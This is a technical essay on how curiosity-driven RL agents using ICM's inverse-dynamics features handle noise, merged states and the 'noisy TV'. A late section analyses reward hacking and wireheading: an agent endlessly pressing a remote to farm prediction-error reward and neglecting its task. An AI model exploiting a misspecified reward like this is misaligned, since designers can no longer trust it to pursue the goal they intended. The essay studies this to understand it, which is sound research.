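Suppose an agent can only move left or right, and a light is on or off at random at each step, with equal probability. The agent cannot affect the light but reacts to it, moving left with probability 0.9 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off. Half of the agent's moves slip and leave it where it was.

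If the move succeeds, the change of position reveals the action and the light adds nothing. If the agent slips, the two positions are identical. Without the light, the best guess is then even odds, since the agent moves left half the time overall. With the light on, the probability of "left" is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and with the light off it is 0.1. The lowest achievable inverse loss changes accordingly:

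| Outcome of the move | Features without the light | Features with the light |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves | 0 | 0 |
| Agent slips | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Average over both | 0.347 | 0.163 |

Including the light lowers the average loss by 0.184, so training favours features that contain it. If the agent never slipped, the average loss would be zero with or without the light in the features, so including it would bring no advantage, however strongly the agent reacted to it. Noise leaks into the features only when the policy depends on it and the transitions leave the action uncertain.

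Such transitions are common. A blocked step looks like standing still, and two buttons may have the same effect. More generally, if the agent slips with probability p and follows the light with probability k, the saving is

p × [ln 2 + k ln k + (1 − k) ln(1 − k)]

For k = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this is the 0.184 from the table. For k = 0.6, it is about 0.010, so when the dependence on the noise is slight, training pushes the encoder much less strongly to keep the noise.

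The inverse model needs the light only in the first observation, which is what the agent saw when it chose its action. But ICM uses the same encoder for both observations, so the light also appears in the second feature vector, which the forward model has to predict. Neither the current light nor the action helps predict the next light, so the curiosity reward includes an irreducible error from predicting it, even though the agent cannot affect the light.

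The remedies for leftover noise do not solve this problem. A bottleneck or weight decay removes information the inverse model does not need, but the light now helps it predict actions. The forward loss does penalise the light's feature. If the feature switches between +1 and −1, it adds 0.1 to the joint loss at β = 0.2, but the better action predictions reduce the loss by 0.8 × 0.184 ≈ 0.147, so the encoder keeps the feature. The encoder can also shrink the feature to a tenth of its size and let the inverse model amplify it tenfold, which preserves the 0.147 reduction and lowers the added loss to 0.001. This would also shrink the unwanted reward, at least until reward normalisation or batch normalisation changes the scale again.

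In an experiment with AC-State, Bastankhah and colleagues found that the learned features were no longer invariant to noise if the policy that collected the data depended even partly on it. Ivashkov and colleagues list the same risk as a limitation of their own method, since a biased policy can make an uncontrollable distractor correlate with the actions.

### The assumption behind the guarantees

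The formal results rule out this leak by assumption. Efroni and colleagues call a policy endogenous if, for every observation x and action a,

π(a | x) = π(a | φ*(x))

where φ* is the true, unknown function that maps an observation to s. Whenever two observations show the same endogenous state, such a policy gives every action the same probability in both, whatever the noise looks like. Efroni and colleagues also prove that the assumption is necessary in general, using a world in which the noise is a single bit that never changes and a policy that copies this bit as its action. The bit is still visible after the move, so it reveals the action, and two later observations with the same s call for different answers.

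Their own algorithm avoids the problem by following open-loop policies, which fix a sequence of actions in advance and so cannot react to anything. They stress that their analysis "critically relies" on this.

Lamb and colleagues assume this condition when they say that the policy collecting the data "does not depend on the exogenous state". They also assume that the policy can take every action in every endogenous state and reach every endogenous state that is reachable. Their proof that the smallest optimal encoder recovers s further assumes that s has finitely many values, that the agent can get from any of them to any other in a bounded number of steps, and that actions change s deterministically. The last assumption would exclude the slipping agent, although the cancellation also holds when moves are random.

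*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) makes the same assumption about the policy and also attributes it to earlier work. It gives the same reason, that noise influencing the policy may end up in the learned representation, but suggests that the assumption might not be necessary in practice.

ICM does nothing to satisfy the condition. Its inverse model learns from transitions that the current policy produces, and the policy network reads the raw frames, including the noise. Giving the policy the features φ instead would help only to the extent that they were already free of noise. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in their own method, where an imperfect encoder can make the exploring agent depend on the noise.

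AC-State reduces the problem by training its inverse model to predict only random actions. When it explores, it takes one uniformly random action, which the inverse model learns to predict, and then follows a plan to a chosen goal. For a one-step inverse model, this would remove the problem completely, because π(a | x) would be the same for every action in every observation, and the light in the example would no longer help predict the action. An ICM agent could train its inverse model this way, but it would have to take random actions on some of its steps, and the inverse loss would still not remove noise that the encoder carried from the start.

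## What the filter discards that the agent needs

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that keep whatever the agent controls or is affected by, such as another driver's car, but the inverse loss favours only what helps to identify the agent's action. These two standards overlap without being the same, and the 2017 paper moves between them. Take a car whose driver pays no attention to the agent:

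| Part of the 2017 paper | What the features should leave out | The other car |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | whatever "cannot affect the agent" | stays |
| Introduction | variations that "do not affect the agent itself" | stays |
| Caption of the ICM diagram | whatever "can not influence or are not influenced by the agent's actions" | drops out, read literally |
| Description of the method | whatever is "not influenced by the agent's actions" | drops out |

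The abstract and introduction describe the goal of the training, while the method section comes closer to describing what the training does. A car that will hit the agent in three seconds matters a great deal to the agent. But until the collision, the inverse model can infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it without using the car. The car helps the inverse model only at the collision, when it starts to affect how the agent moves.

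Burda and colleagues rated the sufficiency of inverse-dynamics features as "maybe", because the features may miss whatever the agent cannot *immediately* affect. That includes other people's cars, but also things the agent controls after a delay, such as a door that opens some seconds after it presses a button, where no single step shows the connection.

### A falling fruit

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues measured this kind of loss in a simple game where the agent moves a paddle left and right to catch a fruit falling from the top of the screen. They collected 50,000 transitions with a random policy, trained an encoder on them through an inverse model, and froze it. A new agent then had to learn the game from the encoder's features alone.

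The agent with inverse-dynamics features learned more slowly and reached a lower final return than an agent with features trained to predict the future. A decoder trained to predict the fruit's position from the inverse features made large errors. The gap between the two kinds of features grew when random coloured circles filled the background. Rakelly and colleagues compare the fruit to a traffic light. A self-driving car does not control the light's colour, so its features may omit that colour, and the car may then run the light.

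An ICM agent's policy network reads the raw frames, so the agent could still see the fruit and learn to catch it if the task rewarded that. But it would lose the curiosity reward for finding out how the fruit behaves.

That loss doesn't necessarily matter. In Super Mario Bros, Pathak and colleagues found that agents trained on curiosity alone learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and runs out of curiosity reward there. This explanation works even if the features don't encode enemies.

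### Two rooms that become one

Missing information can also stop exploration altogether. Suppose an agent can step forward, step back or stand still on a ring of twelve floor tiles. Tiles 1 to 6 are in a room with red walls, tiles 7 to 12 are in a room with blue walls, and doorways join the rooms at both ends. The floor colours repeat white, grey, black all the way round, and each tile has its number on the wall.

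The floor colour is enough to identify every action. In both rooms, a step forward from a white tile leads to grey, a step back leads to black, and standing still leaves the floor white. An encoder that outputs only the floor colour therefore reaches an inverse loss of zero, and adding the wall colour or the number cannot improve on that. An encoder with fewer than three feature values would not work, because the outcomes of the three actions must look different. The minimal encoder reduces twelve tiles to three feature values and merges the two rooms.

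Suppose the agent starts in the red room. The forward model learns that a step forward turns white into grey, grey into black and black into white. The step through the doorway, from tile 6 to tile 7, leads from black to white, exactly like the step from tile 3 to tile 4. The forward error is zero, so the agent gets no curiosity reward for entering the blue room, the unseen half of its world, or for anything it does there.

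An encoder that kept some information irrelevant to predicting actions would do better. Suppose it keeps the wall colour in one extra feature, as +0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue. A forward model trained only on red walls predicts +0.5 in the blue room, so its error is 1. With η = 10, as in the earlier invented examples, the agent earns a reward of 5 for its first step into that room. An information bottleneck would remove this feature along with any leftover noise, since neither helps the inverse model predict the action.

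### Published cases of merging

Several papers give examples in which one-step action prediction merges states that an agent must keep apart. They differ in what goes wrong afterwards.

*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which exploration misses a state. The agent starts at random in one of two states, and two actions later it can be in either of two others, s₇ or s₈. Giving s₇ and s₈ the same features does not make the last action harder to predict. The exploration algorithm trains one policy to reach each distinct feature value. A policy that always goes to s₇ reaches the shared value every time, so the algorithm does not train another to reach s₈.

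This result applies to algorithms that train policies to reach feature values, whereas ICM rewards the agent for its forward model's prediction error. Misra and colleagues also stress that the result describes a worst case and does not show that action prediction fails in practice.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse features can lack information needed to learn the best policy. In their example, two states require different actions to reach a reward. Every action remains identifiable when the features merge these states, but an agent that cannot tell them apart earns only half the best possible return. Also training the features to predict the immediate reward does not help if both states give the same immediate reward. The proof assumes data from every state and perfectly trained models, so more data would not solve the problem. An encoder with the best possible inverse score may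 merge the states, but the proof does not show that training will produce such an encoder.

They also prove that a different objective is always sufficient. It maximises

H(φ′) − H(φ′ | φ, a)

where φ and φ′ are the features before and after the action, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The features should vary a lot overall but be predictable from the previous features and the action. ICM's forward loss resembles only the second term: it favours predictable features without favouring varied ones. The drawback of the full objective is that the features must keep everything predictable, including clocks and other irrelevant things.

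Merging states can make a deterministic world look random. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes four states and two actions with fixed outcomes. After two of the states are merged, an inverse model can still infer the action from each transition. But one action now leads from the merged state to a given neighbour with probability 0.5, even though knowing the agent's previous state and action would make the outcome certain.

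For ICM this would be a new source of irreducible error. It would arise in the ring if the features kept the floor and wall colours but dropped the tile numbers. In the red room, a step forward from a black tile leads to a red wall if the tile is number 3 and a blue wall if it is number 6. If both steps are equally common, the best forecast of the wall feature is 0, which misses by 0.5 each time. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward of 1.25 for every such step, indefinitely, even though the world has no randomness.

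Misra and colleagues avoid merging by training the encoder to distinguish real transitions from fake ones, and Allen and colleagues train on a similar task alongside action prediction. But Efroni and colleagues prove that the criterion behind Misra and colleagues' method also separates states that differ only in their noise. A television with 1,000 possible pictures would turn the ring's 12 tiles into 12,000 states, so the encoder would again keep the noise that action prediction was meant to remove.

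### Boxes the agent pushes

Action prediction can also neglect things that the agent does control. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, consider an agent that pushes a box. The agent's own change of position already reveals the action, so it is unclear why an inverse model would attend to the box. They propose a forward model with two branches instead. One branch predicts what normally happens, without taking the action as input. The other takes the action as input and predicts the difference it makes, including the movement of the box.

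Corcoll and colleagues tested both kinds of features in part of Never Give Up, an exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching feature vectors it has rarely seen in the current episode. In an empty room, the agent with inverse features kept to the walls and corners, while the agent with two-branch features spread out more evenly. They had expected inverse features to look similar wherever the agent takes the same action, which is the two-room problem within a single room. They think the agent preferred walls because actions are hard to predict next to immovable objects.

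In another test, the agent had to push coloured boxes onto blocks of the same colour. Mohamed (2021), in *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment*, a master's thesis from the same project, argues that inverse features represent boxes of every colour alike, so the other boxes are no longer novel once the agent has moved the first one. The maximum score was 5 for agents with two-branch features and 1 for agents with inverse features. These tests are only indirect evidence about ICM because they rewarded agents for rare features, not for forward error.

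### Why curious agents still explore rooms

However, when Pathak and colleagues trained ICM agents in Doom without any task reward, the agents visited many rooms and often crossed the entire map, even though the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away. If the features had kept only what action prediction requires, much of the reward for new rooms should have disappeared, as it does in the ring.

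The most likely explanation is that ICM's features contain more than the inverse model needs, though the 2017 experiments did not measure this. The encoder's random initial weights may let through wall textures and other unneeded details, which training may not remove. The encoder may also fail to ignore a texture it has never seen. If so, ICM's curiosity about new rooms depends on the same imperfection that lets noise through, and a stricter filter could make the agent a worse explorer.

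Other explanations are possible. Doom's rooms and corridors differ in shape, which changes how the view shifts with each step, so even minimal features might capture some of the novelty. Changes in the encoder during training also create prediction errors.

Two experiments fit the inference. Allen and colleagues trained an encoder on noisy images of a 6 × 6 grid, only to predict actions. The inverse loss would have allowed the encoder to represent some squares three steps apart identically, but its features reproduced the whole grid. An agent using these features learned about as well as one whose encoder was also trained to recognise real transitions. Allen and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect the same result in other environments.

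Lamb and colleagues found the opposite with a robot arm that moved between nine positions. When they treated the features of their one-step model as a discrete set of states, the model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, as the theory predicts. So unneeded distinctions survived in continuous features, like ICM's, but disappeared from a small set of discrete states. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show whether using discrete states caused the difference.

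Testing what can be decoded from the features could settle the question. Corcoll and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect movements from an inverse model's features, and scored them by F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In the box-pushing game, the classifiers scored 0.77 for the boxes and 0.56 for the agent. The features therefore carried information about the boxes that was supposedly unnecessary for inverse prediction, although a classifier might have inferred some of this information from the agent's position. The classifiers tested for movement, not colour, so the result is compatible with Mohamed's argument.

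Neither this test nor the search for the falling fruit shows whether the features identify a room. A direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the room from ICM's features in Doom, then check whether agents explore less when their features identify rooms less accurately.

### Predicting the first action of a longer path

The main fix for the merging problem is to predict the first action from two observations several steps apart, as Lamb and colleagues do in AC-State. In the ring, an agent that starts on tile 4 can be on tile 1 or tile 7 three steps later. Both tiles are white, but the agent must have stepped back first to reach one and forward first to reach the other, so the features now have to distinguish the red room from the blue one. The same change separated all nine positions of the robot arm. Lamb and colleagues assumed that the observations need not be more than D steps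 apart, where D is the largest number of steps on the shortest path between any two states. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, show that some worlds require a number of steps that grows with D², and that 2D² + D is enough unless the world is periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps. In periodic worlds the method can fail for any number of steps, so they also train the encoder to make its next features predictable. Not every multi-step objective avoids merging. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (2024), which extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state, identifies one that an encoder can satisfy by solving only the one-step problem.

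Even with longer gaps, the features do not keep the falling fruit or the traffic light, because whatever evolves independently of the agent cancels at any number of steps. The guarantee does not cover the other driver's car, which Pathak and colleagues used to explain what good features should keep. The car can hit the agent, so it does not belong to the independent part of the world, but it moves unpredictably, and the proof requires the controllable part to change deterministically.

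## Why noise the agent can trigger passes through the filter

Uncontrollable noise doesn't affect the best prediction of the agent's action, because the noise is equally likely whatever the agent does. But if the agent has a television remote, pressing it switches the television to one of many equally likely pictures, while any other action leaves the picture unchanged. The picture therefore helps predict the action, so training an encoder to predict actions favors keeping information about the picture.

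Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, divide noise into three types: entirely random, dependent on the state of the world, and dependent on the agent's action. They note that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out the first type but may fail on the third.

### From the button to a permanent reward

In the maze that Burda and colleagues used, the agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. They added a television and a fifth action that changes the channel. This action does not move the agent, so it differs from doing nothing only in what happens on the screen.

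The inverse model can distinguish these two actions only by whether the picture changed. Its only inputs are the feature vectors from before and after the action. If the encoder gives every picture the same features, the two vectors will be identical to each other whichever action was taken. Lowering the inverse loss therefore requires the encoder to give different pictures different features.

The forward model then has to predict those features. Its input includes the button press but not which picture will come up. Its best prediction is an average of all the pictures, which matches none of them, so the error stays high and the agent keeps receiving a reward.

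*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels, where each button press picks one at random. Even after the agent has seen every show, it cannot predict which one will come next.

Pathak and colleagues claimed that the agent would earn no reward for reaching unpredictable states. That claim does not hold here because their argument covers only what the agent's actions do not influence, and pressing the button influences the picture.

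### A television with m pictures

A small example shows how strongly training favours keeping the picture. Suppose the agent presses the button or waits with equal probability, and each press draws one of m pictures at random, possibly the one already showing. The encoder receives only the current picture and represents it as a one-hot vector of m numbers, with a 1 in that picture's position and zeros elsewhere.

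After a press, the forward model does best to predict 1/m in every place. Its expected squared error is

(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1) × (1/m)² = 1 − 1/m

The probability that a press visibly changes the picture is also 1 − 1/m. Adding channels therefore makes the button easier for the inverse model to detect and raises the permanent error by the same amount.

If the picture changes, the inverse model knows that the agent pressed. If it stays the same, the agent probably waited, but may have pressed and drawn the same picture again. The probability of a press is then 1/(m + 1). The average losses follow, with the forward loss counting half the squared error and only half of the steps being presses:

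| Pictures (m) | Chance that a press shows | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Joint loss at β = 0.2 | Average reward per press at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.168 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

A television with one picture gives the agent no information, so the losses in the first row are also those of an encoder that ignores the television. With ten pictures, encoding them cuts the joint loss from 0.55 to 0.18, although it adds a forward error that training cannot remove.

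A larger β gives the forward loss more weight. With ten pictures and features of a fixed size, ignoring the television gives a lower joint loss than encoding it once β exceeds about 0.70. At β = 0.96, the joint loss is 0.03 if the features ignore the television and 0.22 if they encode it.

But the encoder can also shrink its features, and the inverse model can scale them back up. If the encoder marks a picture with 0.1 instead of 1, the forward loss falls to a hundredth of its previous value. At β = 0.96 the joint loss is then about 0.009, lower than the 0.03 that results when the encoder ignores the television. A larger β may therefore produce smaller features that still encode the picture.

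Shrinking the features also cuts the reward for a press from 0.45 to 0.0045. Reward normalisation can restore it if all the features shrink together, and batch normalisation can restore it if only the television's features shrink. Burda and colleagues used both in their maze experiments.

In their code, *dynamics.py*, only the inverse loss trains the encoder, and this loss falls from 0.693 to 0.168 when the features include the ten pictures. Ivashkov and colleagues say that ICM in general trains its encoder this way, but the 2017 version used a joint objective.

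### A way out through stacked frames

The example assumes that the encoder receives one picture at a time, but ICM's observations contain the current frame and the three before it, so the observation after a press includes both the new picture and the old one. An encoder could compare them and output a single feature that is 1 if the picture has just changed and 0 otherwise.

That feature gives the inverse model as much information about the action as the ten-picture code does, but it is much easier to predict. After waiting it is always 0, and after a press it is 1 nine times out of ten. Its expected squared error after a press is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the reward at η = 1 is 0.045 instead of 0.45. The joint loss at β = 0.2 is about 0.14, lower than the 0.18 for encoding the pictures. With more channels the reward would approach zero.

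So agent-triggered noise need not produce a large reward in every inverse-dynamics feature space. Training may not find the change detector, though, because the inverse loss is the same for both encoders, and an encoder with random initial weights already responds differently to different pictures. Only the forward loss favours the change detector, and in the 2018 code that loss's gradient never reaches the encoder.

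### Why the agent keeps pressing

A reward of 0.45 per press is small compared with what a new place might offer, but it does not run out. At a discount of 0.99, pressing forever is worth

0.45 / (1 − 0.99) = 45

Suppose that an unexplored corridor gives a reward of 5 for the first step, and that the reward falls by 10% with each further step as the forward model gets used to the surroundings. Walking down it forever is worth

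5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 46

The corridor's initial reward is eleven times the television's, but its long-run value is only about 2% higher. If the forward model learns enough on the first trip to halve the rewards on the second, the corridor's value drops to 23, while the television's stays at 45.

An agent that carries the remote control can both walk the corridor and press the remote, so the corridor only delays the trap. The agent does best to walk for 23 steps, until the next step would earn less than a press, and then press forever.

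The television becomes more attractive as the agent looks further ahead. At a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 4.5 and the corridor about 26. At 0.999, pressing is worth 450 and the corridor about 50. Designers often want a high discount factor when a task's reward is far away, which is also when they are most likely to add curiosity.

A task reward may not be enough to pull the agent away from noise it can trigger. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay on a personal website, compares an agent that reaches a goal with one that collects intrinsic reward forever. Reaching the goal ends the episode and therefore the intrinsic reward. The essay notes that a designer could in principle make the goal reward large enough to outweigh the endless intrinsic reward, because the total value of that reward cannot exceed the largest weighted reward per step divided by 1 − γ.

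The Doom task shows how large it might have to be. From the farthest room, the vest is about 350 steps away, so its reward of 1 is worth 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03 at the start. With the ten-picture television added and a curiosity reward weight of 0.01, which Burda and colleagues used in some preliminary Atari tests, pressing forever would be worth 0.45, fifteen times as much as the vest. This leaves out any normalisation and any curiosity reward on the way to the vest, which would fade as the route became familiar.

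The trap could weaken, however, if the agent presses on almost every step, because the inverse model can then predict "press" without using the screen. Ignoring the ten pictures raises the inverse loss by 0.53 when the agent presses on half its steps, but by only 0.02 when it presses on 99% of them. The forward loss meanwhile grows as the agent presses more often, because there are more unpredictable pictures to predict.

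If β is 0.2, the feature size is fixed and the forward loss trains the encoder, then ignoring the television becomes the better solution once the agent presses on about 95% of its steps. The encoder might then drop the pictures, and the agent, with less curiosity reward for pressing, might move away. Its actions would then be more varied, which would make the pictures useful again. If the forward loss does not train the encoder, nothing drives this cycle, because extra information never raises the lowest possible inverse loss. The pictures can then stay in the features however often the agent presses.

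### Outcomes that only look random

The forward model can fail in the same way even when nothing in the world is random, because it lacks information or is too weak. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists both among the causes of prediction error, but only error from having seen too few similar examples is useful as an exploration reward.

Missing information can exactly reproduce the noisy television. Suppose the ten pictures come from a fixed, repeating playlist of 100 entries, and each press moves it on by one entry. The playlist contains every ordered pair of pictures exactly once, including each picture followed by itself. The pairs overlap, so the second picture of one pair is the first picture of the next. Anyone who knows the current position can predict the next picture with certainty.

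A forward model that receives only the current picture cannot predict the next one. Each picture appears ten times in the playlist and is followed by a different picture each time, so all ten successors are equally likely given the current picture. The model's expected squared error after a press is again 0.9. The inverse loss and the value of pressing forever are also unchanged. The sequence repeats every 100 presses, but the agent would get as much reward from it as from random pictures.

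Memory is a simple remedy here. The pictures at the last two different playlist positions would identify the current position, so a forward model that remembered them could bring its error to zero. A stack of recent frames might provide this memory when the agent presses repeatedly, but not after a pause long enough to fill the stack with copies of one picture. Even a longer memory could be insufficient for a longer playlist.

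The same problem can arise when the observation contains enough information but the model is too weak to use it. In DMLab, a collection of 3D environments, the agent has a laser-like gadget that marks walls. Savinov and Lillicrap report that ICM agents kept tagging walls, which was useless for the task, instead of searching the maze for its reward. They write that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has.

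*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as creating interesting pictures for itself by firing the gadget, much as it could with the remote control. Firing leaves the agent in the same place, so the marks from the shot help the inverse model recognise the action, but their exact appearance is hard to predict. A larger forward model might eventually predict the marks well enough to end the trap, but it could not do so with a truly random television.

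### Features or reward

Pathak and colleagues wanted inverse-dynamics features to keep whatever the agent can control. If the agent can change the channel on a noisy TV, it controls when the channel changes, so the features keep the television as intended, even though they were supposed to solve the noisy-TV problem.

Removing everything random that the agent can trigger would also remove things that matter. In a card game, the agent triggers a random outcome whenever it draws from the deck. If it received no curiosity reward for the cards, it would have no reason to find out what they do. The features should include the cards, and the reward for drawing one should fade once the agent has learned how the deck works.

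Jarrett and colleagues explain the difference with a bet on a hidden dice roll. A player bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted this, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown one to five. Given that hidden fact, the result is obvious to someone who knows the rules, and further bets would teach them nothing. Similarly, someone who knows that the button picks a channel at random would learn nothing from pressing it again. Prediction error does not measure this kind of understanding, because it stays high even after the agent has nothing left to learn about the button.

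Jarrett and colleagues also use the general mathematical result that any random environment can be described as a fixed rule that combines the state and the action with a random number drawn independently of both. For the television, suppose a new channel number is drawn at every step but appears on the screen only if the agent presses the button. The agent influences the picture but not the number. Because the picture depends on both the number and the button press, the encoder cannot keep all the information about the picture without also keeping the number.

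The main fault is therefore that the reward counts every prediction error, even when the agent has nothing to learn from it. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) supports this. In one of its experiments, an agent with inverse-dynamics features avoided a natural trap in an Atari game once its reward subtracted the randomness it had learned to expect.

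The features still contribute, because training on actions strongly favours keeping whatever the button changes, whereas an encoder trained for another purpose might happen to drop the television. The change detector also shows that better features could greatly reduce the reward while keeping some of the button's effect. But this works only because the agent can recognise a press without identifying the picture. In a card game where later moves depend on which card came up, features that recorded only that a card had been drawn would leave out information the agent needs.

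### Self-gratification and reward hacking

Several authors describe the agent as trapping itself. Burda and colleagues write that an agent that is the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". Savinov and colleagues describe an agent that finds a way to "instantly gratify itself" and call the result "couch-potato" behaviour. Savinov and Lillicrap compare it to procrastination.

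These descriptions capture how easily the agent can produce the reward, but they can mislead. Every curiosity reward comes from the agent's own calculations, including the reward for entering a new room. The button differs from the new room because the agent can produce the same error again and again without learning anything. The agent also isn't strictly the source of the randomness, since it controls only when the television switches to a random channel. It keeps pressing the button because the learning algorithm makes actions with above-average returns more frequent, which requires no wish for gratification.

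"Reward hacking" is a more precise name. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for agents that exploit a badly specified reward, one that correctly measures what its designers built it to measure but poorly captures what they wanted. The remote control fits this definition well. ICM correctly calculates the forward model's error in predicting the next picture, but the designers wanted exploration and used prediction error as a stand-in for it.

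The same paper uses "wireheading" only for interference with how the reward is computed or observed, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, defines it more narrowly, as direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm. The button does neither, because the formula, the networks' training procedure and the reward signal all work as designed.

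The forum post has a separate category for tampering with a reward function's inputs so that they match those of a desirable situation. A television in a maze does not quite fit this category, because the agent receives a true image of a real screen. The Atari experiments by Mavor-Parker and colleagues are a less clear case. The added action replaces the next game frame with an unrelated random image, so the agent changes the input to its curiosity module without producing a corresponding scene in the game. However, the images do not imitate unexplored parts of the game and only cause a similar prediction error.

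*Goal Hijacking* distinguishes reward hacking from goal hijacking, in which the pursuit of intrinsic reward completely replaces the task. Goal hijacking can happen even if curiosity works perfectly, for instance in a world so large that the agent always finds something new and never turns to its goal. An agent that keeps changing TV channels in a maze with a goal has both problems, because it neglects the task and does not explore.

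If there is no task, whether channel switching is a problem depends on what the designers wanted from curiosity. Savinov and colleagues ask whether it should count as curious behaviour and answer "Maybe", objecting only that it does not help the agent reach its goal. Channel switching is legitimate if the designers want the agent to seek surprise for its own sake, but if they want it to learn about its world, only the first few presses of the remote control are useful.

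## Experiments with distractors the agent cannot influence

Inverse-dynamics features should easily filter out noise that the agent cannot influence, but training can still leave some of it in them. The theory does not predict how much harm this does in practice. Pathak and colleagues ran one experiment on this in 2017, in their Doom maze.

### White noise over 40% of the view

The agent has to find a vest that always lies in the same place. Pathak and colleagues made the search harder by starting the agent farther away. In the "sparse" setting, every episode starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting the distance is 350 steps. They used the A3C algorithm to train a plain agent, an ICM agent and an agent whose reward was its error in predicting the next image, with three runs of each. The pixel-prediction agent had no inverse model, and extra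 layers turned its forward model's output back into an image.

Without noise, the ICM agent scored 100% when it started 270 steps from the goal, and the plain agent scored 0%. The pixel-prediction agent also learned this task, about as quickly as ICM. When the agents started 350 steps from the goal, the plain agent and the pixel-prediction agent never succeeded, while ICM scored 100% in 66% of its runs, presumably two out of three.

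Pathak and colleagues then returned to the 270-step start and replaced a fixed region covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The pixel-prediction agent did much worse than it had without noise, while ICM still found the vest. It is unclear how reliably ICM did so, because it got "a perfect score" according to the paper's text but succeeded "most of the times" according to the caption of the results plot. With three runs, the two descriptions could differ by a single failure.

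In a frame of 42 by 42 pixels, the patch covers roughly 706 pixels. If each noisy pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the best prediction is mid-grey, and the squared error averages 1/12 per pixel. The patch then adds about 59 to a reward based on summed pixel error at every step, with a standard deviation of about 2. This fluctuation is large enough to hide a new corridor that raises the error by only 1.

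The experiment therefore tests whether the useful part of the reward can still guide the agent when noise is present. It barely tests whether noise can attract the agent, because the agent sees the same amount of noise wherever it stands and whichever way it turns. The agent can stop the noise only by finding the vest, which ends the episode. An agent that receives a large constant reward per step therefore has a reason to avoid the vest, which may be part of why the pixel-prediction agent failed.

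ICM's success also doesn't prove that its features excluded all the noise. A small remainder would have raised the reward by a similar amount everywhere, which the agent could have tolerated. But the ICM reward must have kept a good deal of useful information despite the patch. In a separate check, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions, and none of those agents reached the goal.

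How much action prediction contributed is less clear, because the two curious agents differed in two ways. ICM predicted 288 features instead of a whole image, and it learned those features by predicting actions. Testing an agent with 288 untrained features would have separated the two effects. The result may also depend on the environment, since in DMLab an ICM agent scored below the plain agent under uncontrollable noise.

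### Atari scores and new Mario levels

In 2018, Burda and colleagues compared inverse-dynamics features with random, untrained features on 48 Atari games, but they didn't add any noise. They trained agents on curiosity alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

That lead is narrow, at about 26 of 48 games. If each game were a fair coin toss, a given side would win at least 26 about a third of the time.

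Even a wide lead would have shown little about filtering, because the score measures how well an agent's curiosity happens to match what the game rewards. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. Features can also help or hinder this for reasons unrelated to noise, such as how stable they are during training. Burda and colleagues also report that they did not see the problem of randomness in their game experiments, so a filter would have had little to remove.

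An uncontrollable distractor once appeared by accident. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball going for so long that the emulator broke and began cycling through random background colours, and the policy collapsed. But the game had also stopped responding to the agents' actions, so no feature space could have prevented the collapse.

The tests on Super Mario Bros are somewhat more relevant to distractors the agent cannot influence. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Level 1-1 and then on another level, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. Both kinds of features carried over to Level 1-2, which has the same daytime colours. Level 1-3 has a night-time colour scheme, and there the earlier training helped only the agent with inverse-dynamics features. This suggests that features trained to predict actions depend less on colour, which is irrelevant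 to how Mario moves. But the colours change only once, between levels, and a forward model can learn to predict the new ones, whereas it cannot learn to predict white noise. Burda and colleagues call for more analysis across more environments.

The policy network reads the raw frames, so it can depend on colours even if the reward does not. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on a daytime level of Mario and ran it on other levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 319 on another daytime level but only 32 on a dark one. After more training on the dark level, with curiosity alone, it reached 466. An agent trained only on the dark level, for the same number of iterations as this extra training, reached 400.

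### A maze with flickering walls

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a better controlled test. Its agent trains an encoder φ to predict actions, as in ICM, but has no forward model. Instead, it stores the current episode's feature vectors in a memory and earns a bonus for reaching states whose feature vectors are rare in that memory.

The bonus for an observation x depends on its nearest neighbours φᵢ in the memory:

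r = 1 / (√(Σᵢ K(φ(x), φᵢ)) + 0.001)

K(φ(x), φᵢ) = 0.001 / (d²/dₘ² + 0.001)

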